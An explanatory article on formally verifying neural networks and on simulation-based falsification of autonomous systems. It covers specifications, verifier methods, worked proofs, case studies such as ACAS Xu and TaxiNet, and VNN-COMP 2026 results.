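# Automating the Formal Verification of Neural Networks, from Writing the Specification to Checking It

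## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what are the steps?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it fails. Testing alone cannot settle this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs and a tester can run only finitely many. Researchers started with networks that steer aircraft and other autonomous machines, and later took up image classifiers, power-grid models and malware detectors. Since 2020 they have compared their verification programs in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen programs and 3,618 problems in the latest round.

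### Networks, specifications and verifiers

To prove properties of a trained network, we treat it as a function f that takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers, written f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. The numbers may represent pixels, speeds or a loan applicant's age. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds fixed constants and, in the most common design, replaces every negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

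An invented example is a small network that controls a car's brakes. It receives the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and the closing speed in metres per second, and returns a brake command between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). The requirement is that the brake command is at least 0.5 whenever the gap is at most 20 m and the closing speed is at least 10 m/s.

Most requirements that people verify have the same shape. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

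for all x in ℝᵐ: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

P is the precondition, which selects the inputs that the specification covers (gap ≤ 20 and closing speed ≥ 10). Q is the postcondition, which the outputs for those inputs must satisfy (brake ≥ 0.5). The whole statement is the specification. It restricts outputs only where P is true, so at a gap of 21 m any brake command satisfies it, including no braking.

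A counterexample is a concrete input that meets the precondition and whose output breaks the postcondition. For example, if the network breaks the postcondition by returning 0.3 for a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once on that input. A verdict that the specification holds has no such quick check, because it covers every input in the set.

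A verifier is a program that takes a network and a query and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". The query is the specification in low-level form, usually negated, so the verifier searches for an x that makes P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. If no such x exists, the specification holds. Papers therefore mark a proved property UNSAT (nothing satisfies the query) and a violated one SAT, the reverse of what a newcomer would expect. Most verifiers bound the values that each layer can produce and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. If the verifier runs out of time before it reaches an answer, it returns "unknown".

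A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is violated, and complete if it always reaches "holds" or "violated" given enough time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, claim that it is sound in general and complete for ReLU networks. Reaching an answer can take a very long time, though. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

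Proving a method sound also doesn't guarantee that the program implementing it is sound. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but ran it with rounded computer arithmetic for speed, and they say this version has no soundness guarantee. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools at least once returned an incorrect result or omitted a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and solved 3,164 instances. Agate, a newcomer, did so 955 times, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

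### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people verify into three groups. The usual choice for image classifiers is local robustness, which requires that small changes to one given input x₀ leave the network's decision alone:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, ε is a small limit that somebody has to choose, and "class" is the decision that the outputs represent. Katz and colleagues checked this property on a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using five arbitrary inputs and limits from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, the decision stayed the same for every change up to 0.1. At the other two, it changed for some change within 0.05 but for none within 0.025. They expected robustness to vary from input to input, so people would have to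 set the acceptable limit for each one separately.

Local robustness suits automation because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, so a program can generate one specification per image in a dataset. It is also weak for that reason, since a network that misreads a stop sign in the same way across all the nearby inputs still satisfies the formula above.

Properties over all inputs have no reference point x₀. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two nearby inputs produce nearby outputs. Since this compares two runs, Katz and colleagues put two copies of the network side by side and treated them as one larger function. With the doubled size and unrestricted inputs, the proof took so much computation that they managed it only for small networks. The 2026 competition had a benchmark in this group, cersyve, whose networks are meant to identify the states from which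 a controlled machine stays safe. Its specifications require two inequalities to hold at every point of a bounded state space. Three tools solved all twelve instances, half of which were violated, but these networks are tiny, with roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

Domain-specific properties depend on what the network's inputs and outputs represent. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to replace the table in under 3 MB. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear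 of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects which of the 45 networks to run based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated the properties. In English, property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The formal version in *Reluplex* reads:

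- Precondition: distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, angle between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, relative heading at least 3.10 radians, own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's speed at least 960 feet per second.
- Postcondition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be the right advice with that much time left.

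The formula is much narrower than the English sentence. It covers only fast aircraft in a 300-foot band of distances, and it misses some head-on encounters. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.12 radians is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the condition "at least 3.10" excludes it. The proof is valid, but someone who had read only the English would overestimate what it covers.

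### The workflow

A verification project goes through eight steps, some of them more than once.

1. State the requirement. People do this. For the braking controller, a safety engineer has to decide that 20 m, 10 m/s and 0.5 are the right numbers, and nothing in the network supplies them.

2. Write the specification. People choose the content, and scripts often produce the copies. For a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, Collins Aerospace gave the competition a script that picks test inputs at random and writes robustness properties around them. The same script writes monotonicity properties, which require the output to move in a set direction as the input shifts. For properties of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the prediction lies in that range", the company supplied a ready-made set instead. The braking requirement belongs with those.

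3. Translate the specification into a query. This is still mostly a person's job. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, call the translation "currently manual, error-prone, and tool-specific". Their prototype automates it with a language model, but for images it still asks the user to approve the region it has located before it builds the query. For the controller, the query asks for a gap of at most 20, a closing speed of at least 10 and a brake command below 0.5.

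4. Export the network. A program writes the file, normally in a format called ONNX, but people do much of the preparation, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. Sometimes the network itself has to change. One team in the competition had a database index built from several small networks in a tree, with a switch between them that was awkward or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the team trained a single larger network in its place. Any proof then concerns the replacement. Re-exporting an unchanged model is less trouble: Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, designed the new version of the common query language so that a fresh export does not force anyone to rewrite the query.

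5. Run the verifier. A program does this unaided once somebody has set it up. In the competition, scripts install each tool and hand it a network, a query and a time limit. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had run out of time on five of them in 2017.

6. Judge the answer. Programs and people share this step. A program can confirm a counterexample by feeding it to the network, as Ladner and colleagues did for every counterexample in the competition. Whether the violation matters is for a person to decide, and Katz and colleagues had to decide it both ways. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, and the verdict was that this was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.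 Property 8 limits the advice after a "weak left" when vertical separation is large. Its counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the original lookup table, one that simulations had also turned up, and the plan was to retrain. After an "unknown", somebody must choose between allowing more time and asking about a smaller set of inputs.

7. Repair the network or the specification. A person decides which of the two is at fault. Suppose the verifier returns a counterexample for the braking controller with a gap of −3 m. No car will ever meet that input. The engineer simply forgot to rule out negative gaps, so the specification needs a lower bound and the network can stay as it is. A failure at 18 m and 12 m/s calls for retraining, perhaps with the counterexample added to the training data, and there a program does the bulk of the work.

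8. Check again after each change. A program can repeat the whole run, provided that somebody starts it. Retraining alters the weights and so produces a different function, and every earlier proof lapses, including proofs of properties that nobody meant to touch. When only the query has changed, some of the work can survive. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of conditions which an earlier run has ruled out, and reuses them in a later run. The later query must concern the same network and must only narrow the earlier one. Adding the forgotten lower bound on the gap would qualify, and retraining the controller would not.

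## What do simulation testing tools offer, and what do formal methods add?

A verifier examines the network alone. For the braking controller, it would consider only the two input numbers and the one output number, not the car, road or camera. Developers of self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft usually test the whole system instead. They run it through many simulated situations and look for one in which it breaks a stated property. Researchers call this search falsification. As with any testing, finding no failure doesn't prove that the property always holds.

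### A simulation toolchain, step by step

*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source toolkit of the same name that links all the parts of such a search. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet's neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A handwritten controller turns those estimates into a steering angle.

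The chain starts with a scenario language, which in VerifAI is Scenic. In a Scenic program, a value can be a range or a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. The TaxiNet program draws a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, leaves out rain two times in three, and starts the aircraft up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30° off course. A program can also state constraints, for example that rain comes only with clouds that can produce it. Each draw gives a different concrete scene, so one short program can generate an unlimited number of tests. *VAST* (2026), which presents a toolchain for testing self-driving software, chose Scenic for this reason over OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard. OpenSCENARIO's 1.x versions describe one fixed scenario at a time. Version 2.0 added constraints, but *VAST* still judged Scenic better at sampling from distributions.

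Next, a simulator runs the scene. A common choice for cars is CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. It includes ready-made cities and highways, many vehicle models, and simulated cameras, radar and lidar (a laser distance sensor). For TaxiNet, the simulator was X-Plane, a flight simulator that rendered the camera images and computed the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds per run. VerifAI sends the simulator a configuration and receives a trace, which is a record of what happened.

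A sampler picks the next scene. Passive samplers don't use earlier results. They draw at random or follow a Halton sequence, which spreads the points evenly. Active samplers use earlier results to search for failures. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, draws more often from regions where runs have failed. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared three samplers on driving scenarios in CARLA. Cross-entropy sampling found the most failures. A sampler that also kept returning to rarely tried regions found slightly fewer, but they were more varied. The Halton sequence found the fewest. Running five simulations at once gave roughly three to five times as many runs in half an hour.

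After each run, a monitor scores the trace against a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline:

always (CTE ≤ 1.5),

where CTE, the cross-track error, is the distance from the centreline in metres. An aircraft that starts 8 m off would break this at once, so for those runs Fremont and colleagues weakened the property: the aircraft must come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and then stay there. The monitor returns a number as well as a verdict. For the formula above, the number is 1.5 minus the largest deviation in the run, so an aircraft that strays by 1.2 m scores 0.3 and one that strays by 4 m scores −2.5. An active sampler can follow these scores downhill even before it has found a failure.

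For the last part, the report, VerifAI stores the settings and score of each run in a table. In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weakened property only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Plots of the table showed poor tracking in the early morning, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons. The afternoon light was good, but Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimates. None of the failures recurred, so the controller did not cause them.

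They then retrained the network on the same number of images, this time drawn from the Scenic program. The share of runs that met the property rose to 82%, and the share that left the runway fell to 3.9%. With images chosen by a Halton sequence, the figures were 83% and 0.6%, though the runway intersection still caused failures. VerifAI automated the sampling, running, scoring and tabulating, while people supplied the property, the ranges and the hunch about the shadow.

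### Other ways to choose the runs

Searching for violations of temporal-logic formulas predates VerifAI. S-TaLiRo, a 2011 tool, automated this search for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches between modes. Dreossi and colleagues cite S-TaLiRo as an existing falsification tool and say they were the first to extend such techniques to systems with learned components.

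NASA's AdaStress replaces the sampler with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to rewards. AdaStress learns which regions of the input space are most likely to produce a failure, so it needs few runs even when the space is large. It treats the system under test as a black box and takes into account how likely each situation is. Agogino reports in *AI Verification Tools*, without giving figures, that AdaStress found previously unknown failure conditions in a case study named xSu.

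VIVAS automates an earlier step, deciding which kinds of situation to test. With Scenic, a person still has to write down "a car cuts in from the left". Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, instead gave a simplified model of three cars on a highway to a model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a model. For each situation of interest, VIVAS uses the model checker to try to prove that the situation can never arise. If it can arise, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of moves that produces the situation, and VIVAS translates this into a CARLA scenario.

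Goyal and colleagues generated 144 situations this way and ran each in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, for a total of 1,728 runs for each of four published AI drivers. Interfuser had the best coverage, but only 90 of the 144 situations occurred in its runs, partly because CARLA's cars accelerate and brake much harder than the simplified model assumed. It hit a car in front in 253 runs. The driver called TCP had only 19 such crashes, but it never reached its destination in 1,020 runs because it stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane. If Goyal and colleagues had checked only for crashes, TCP would have done far better than the others, but they also required the car to reach its destination.

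### Scenarios from language models

Writing scenarios is slow, and since about 2024 researchers have used language models for parts of it. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn the Texas traffic handbook into structured descriptions of a road, its traffic and the relevant rule, then translated these into CARLA tests. The tests exposed faults in three driving systems: MMFN ran a stop sign, Autoware hit the vehicle in front, and LAV did not react to a pedestrian crossing the road.

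In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) extended the approach from general traffic rules to reports of specific crashes in a US database, which often have gaps. Language models often make syntax errors when asked to write Scenic code directly, so GPT-4o mini only fills in a form with the weather, road layout, vehicles and broken rule, using the report's text and sketch. A template then turns the form into a Scenic program, with ranges for details such as speed. On 50 cases, the forms matched human-written ones 100% for weather and road, 98% for the broken rule and 97% for the vehicles' behaviour. Scenic drew 2,000 variants of each scenario, and Safa and colleagues report that these consistently triggered the intended violations.

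That last result is weaker evidence about the driving software than it seems. One scenario reproduced a brake failure by forcing the car into the junction, which made a collision there inevitable. When a crash report omits the speed or the direction of the other car, the program assumes 10 m/s and oncoming traffic, so some of what it tests comes from the programmers rather than the crash. People also chose the California traffic rules that the monitor checks each run against.

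Newer projects vary the method. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes at writing Scenic programs, *Chat2Scenic* (2026) gives the model retrieved reference material over several rounds, and *PlannerForge* (2026) uses language-model agents to test motion planners, the software that chooses a vehicle's path. All three generate situations to run in simulation. Generating a specification for a verifier is harder, because a verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong property if the specification is wrong.

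### Why the simulation tools fit together more easily

A simulation tool only has to run the system and score the result. In VerifAI, the controller and the perception software can be any executable code, and the simulator is also a black box. If Boeing replaces TaxiNet's network with a larger one that has a different design, the Scenic program, the monitor and the table stay the same. A verifier has to read the weights and handle every operation in the network, so it might not support the new design.

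Simulation testing can also handle larger networks than formal verification can. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) describe simulation-based falsification of driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. They consider most realistic, state-of-the-art networks out of reach for formal verification. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a catalogue of tools for systems with learned components, reflects the difference by listing VerifAI under "Integrated Tools" and the neural network verifiers under a separate heading.

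Simulation also makes the property easier to state. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, so the perception network is very hard to specify on its own. VerifAI instead checks the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which people can describe in metres and seconds. In the driving experiments of Viswanadha and colleagues, for instance, the centres of two vehicles had to stay at least 5 m apart.

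Linking the tools together has saved a lot of work on running tests but very little on deciding what counts as a failure. Somebody still has to choose the 5 m figure, just as Boeing had to supply the 1.5 m figure for TaxiNet and Goyal and colleagues had to think of requiring arrival.

### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would still have had a 5% chance:

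(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

For many purposes that is a good result, but the tests could still miss rare failures. Suppose a tester draws gaps evenly between 0 and 20 m and closing speeds evenly between 10 and 40 m/s, and the network brakes too weakly only in a region measuring 2 cm of gap by 0.03 m/s of closing speed. A random test lands in that region with probability one in a million, so 10,000 tests all miss it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. For a 95% chance of hitting it, the tester would need about three million runs. Viswanadha and colleagues say that one simulation can take a minute or more. At a minute each, three million runs would take one machine nearly six years.

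The 0.03% bound also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Active samplers break this condition by design, so Viswanadha and colleagues computed 95% intervals only for the Halton sequence, which they treated as an approximation of random sampling. The better a sampler is at finding failures, the less useful its failure count is for estimating how often the system fails. The bound also applies only to the distribution in the scenario program. If real traffic produces the bad patch more often than an even draw does, the real failure rate is higher.

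A proof has none of these gaps inside its precondition. If a sound verifier returns "holds" for the braking specification, there is no such patch, however small or improbable. But the proof does not apply outside the precondition or after retraining. It also does not cover worn brakes or a sensor that misreads the distance, whereas the 0.03% applies to the entire simulated car, including its sensors and brakes. Proving something about the car also requires a model of the controller's physical surroundings.

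Some newer tools combine simulation testing with formal proof. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) split a simulated emergency-braking system into parts and proved what they could about each in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. The car measures the distance ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. Vin and colleagues proved that if the radar and the laser are both accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. They assumed that these two sensors perform as their makers guarantee under stated conditions. This established the accuracy of the distance reading without simulation in 35% of the scenes, so they devoted all their testing to the other 65%.

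Eight hours of testing showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. The same amount of testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. The higher bound depends on the guarantees being correct and assumes that full braking works at least 99% of the time. Writing the Lean proofs by hand took significant time. For a second case of similar complexity, a drone flying along a wall, Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

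*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses proof to shorten the search for failures. A control program that takes one of k branches at each of H steps can follow k^H sequences of branches, too many to simulate. RampoNN computes bounds on the behavior of whole groups of sequences, discards the groups that are provably safe and sends the rest to a falsifier. On a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98.27%. Discarding a group is sound only if the neural network that models the physics is as accurate as its users claim.

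### Proving steering between the test cases

In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher compare simulated driving with formal proof on the same neural networks. They trained small networks in the CARLA simulator to steer a car from camera images at a constant 20 mph on two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The largest network had about 102,000 ReLU units. The car had 0.668 m (2.19 feet) to spare on either side before it left its lane.

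To ask about fog of every strength, they took two pictures from the same spot, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The picture goes from clear at s = 0 to full fog at s = 1, so the precondition has one unknown number instead of thousands of unknown pixel values. At each of many positions along the road (133 on the arterial), the verifier split the range of s into 16 pieces and computed how far the steering could drift from its value on the clear picture.

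The postcondition needed more judgement. A small steering error Δδ, held for T seconds at speed v in a car with wheelbase L, moves the car sideways by about v²T²Δδ/(2L). Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, so an error of roughly 0.84 degrees would move the car by the spare 0.668 m. They first applied this tolerance to the worst single frame, but that rejected networks that drove well, so they required the average drift over the whole lap to stay below it instead.

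Each cell below gives the outcome of the driven laps, then the outcome of the proof attempt. The table omits the four clear-weather cases because the proof is trivial when the picture is unchanged.

| Condition | Highway, clear-trained | Highway, mixed-trained | Arterial, clear-trained | Arterial, mixed-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | stayed in lane; proved | stayed in lane; proved | left lane; not proved | stayed in lane; not proved |
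| Night | left lane; not proved | stayed in lane; proved | left lane; not proved | stayed in lane; not proved |
| Low sun | left lane; not proved | stayed in lane; proved | left lane; not proved | stayed in lane; proved |

The proof and driving results agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no network with a proof left its lane. In the other two cases, the network stayed in its lane but had no proof. The verifier covered conditions that the laps did not, because it let the strength of the fog or darkness differ at every position, while CARLA applies one strength to the whole road. Testing every combination of ten strengths at 133 positions would take 10^133 drives. The verifier covered all of these combinations, and every strength in between, in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

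Ghalan and colleagues chose T by observing the drift at which highway laps began to leave the lane, so the agreement on the highway is less impressive than it looks. But the highway results stay the same across a fairly wide range of T, and the arterial study reused the same value.

Ghalan and colleagues report that the clear-trained network's average drift on the arterial was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it. At 41% strength, the drift reached 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. They conclude that the network failed at strengths between the test cases, and that this explains why the car left its lane on every attempted lap.

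The explanation does not fit the paper's own data. The car left its lane in 100% fog, where its average drift was well within tolerance, so a problem at 41% fog cannot have caused the failure. The postcondition is a more likely cause. Errors to the left and right cancel in an average over the lap, so a car can leave its lane on one bend while its average drift stays small. If so, a proof that the average is within tolerance does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. The mixed-trained network in low sun has such a proof, but it used up the entire 2.19 feet on its worst lap.

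The intermediate strengths may still be dangerous. Nobody has driven the arterial at 41% fog or 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test such predictions next.

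## How do verifiers reach an answer, and how much do they do unaided?

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a verifier bounds the values in each layer and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

### A proof by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y is at most 1.5.

Bound propagation carries the range of each value forward through the layers, and its simplest form uses intervals. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this range doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't refute it either, since no input gives y = 2. To get h₁ = 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, and then h₂ is 0. The upper bound is too high because interval propagation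 treats h₁ and h₂ as independent.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds in each. A natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and h₂ = 0. So y is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1. Again y is at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds. If either case had still allowed y to exceed 1.5, the verifier would have split that case again. It could also have split an input range. Halving the range of x₁ gives y ≤ 1.5 in both halves, which is just enough to prove the claim.

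Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For d = x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) never rises above the line (d + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (d + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−d + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels d and gives y ≤ 1. Linear bounds succeed here because they record how each value depends on the inputs.

Straight-line bounds can also leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum. The function ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best straight-line bound is 0.75. To prove that the function stays below 0.6, a verifier has to split on the sign of d, which gives a bound of 0.5 when d is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a deep network, such gaps add up from layer to layer.

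### Why the cases multiply

A verifier needs to split on a ReLU only if the ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so the upper limit is 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier avoids most of these cases because good bounds fix the sign of many ReLUs' inputs and often settle a whole branch at once.

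Splitting the inputs has the same problem. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five input ranges gives only 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 input ranges of a small colour image would give 2^3072. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

This growth fits Katz and colleagues' proof that the problem is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, illustrates the difficulty using 3-SAT, the classic hard problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT problems into small networks, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Half of each network evaluates the conditions, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when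 some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

Instances are usually easier than the worst case. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 of these instances, which had up to 100 variables.

### How the main tools differ

Most verifiers begin with an attack, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove the property. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a permitted input and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the output closer to a violation. In experiments with α,β-CROWN on four sets of image problems, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) found that this attack produced a counterexample for every violated instance before branching began. The families of tools differ mainly in how they prove that no counterexample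 exists.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains that the inputs in its precondition must form a box, with a range for each number. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the tool tries to show that a function F is positive on the whole box. For the claim above, F would be 1.5 − y, ignoring the case where y is exactly 1.5. The tool computes a linear lower bound on F and finds the bound's minimum over the box. If the minimum isn't positive, it splits the box and repeats, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

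The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, so the tool can adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound. The β refers to extra terms that let the tool use the conditions of a split, such as d ≥ 0, when computing the bounds. For small networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a commercial optimiser.

**SAT-style search.** NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, treats the sign of each ReLU's input as a true-or-false variable, as a 3-SAT solver would. When its bounds rule out a combination of signs, it records the conflict and skips every later branch with the same combination. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* adds similar reasoning to α,β-CROWN. On all four image benchmarks, the combination proved more properties and took less time on average, and the added reasoning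 took 0.2% to 6% of the total running time.

**Set propagation.** NNV, CORA, nnenum and PyRAT push a geometric description of the whole input set through the network. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as all points of the form

x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, with Pa ≤ q.

The point c is the anchor, the v's are directions, and the inequalities Pa ≤ q limit how far the set extends along them. For the inputs of the small network, c is (0.5, 0.5), the directions are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the coefficients a₁ and a₂ run from −1 to 1. An exact analysis cuts the star in two at each unstable ReLU. In the example, one piece gets the extra condition a₁ ≥ a₂ and the other gets the reverse. The number of stars can therefore double at every unstable ReLU, so tools have modes that need less computation and keep one slightly oversized star.

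CORA and PyRAT mainly use zonotopes, which are stars whose only condition is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A zonotope also gives y ≤ 1 for the small network without a split, because h₁ and h₂ both still depend on the same a₁ and a₂.

An **SMT solver** looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, applies this method to neural networks. For the small network, the constraints are the network's equations plus y > 1.5. The solver first solves the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs, so it might assign h₁ = h₂ = 1. These values violate the ReLU constraints, because h₁ = 1 requires d = 1 and h₂ = 1 requires d = −1. The solver tries to repair the values and, if repairs keep failing, splits the problem into cases by the sign of d. Cordeiro and colleagues list Marabou among the leading verifiers, but it did not compete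 in 2025 or 2026.

### What the competition measures

The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, presented in Lisbon in July, had 24 benchmarks in its regular track and six in its extended track. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each incorrect one and gets nothing for "unknown". The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 12 instances count as much as one with 1,080. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

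| Tool | Place in 2026 | Score (maximum 2,400) | Solved, of 3,373 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | – |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 2 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 5 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 4 |
| Bright | 7 | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 1,677 | – |
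| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
| ACT | 10 | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 450.8 | 559 | 7 |
| Agate | 13 | 0 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with 600 points out of 600 against 574 for Vibecheck and 478 for PyRAT.

The surprising entry was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, whose core method dates from 2018, and the judges found no incorrect answers. It mostly uses published techniques, though Wehbe and Bak think its GPU solver for branching may be new. Their laboratory's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh.

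Penalties can affect the rankings. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 incorrect or incomplete answers reduced its score to zero. Without those penalties, it would have narrowly beaten PyRAT to third place.

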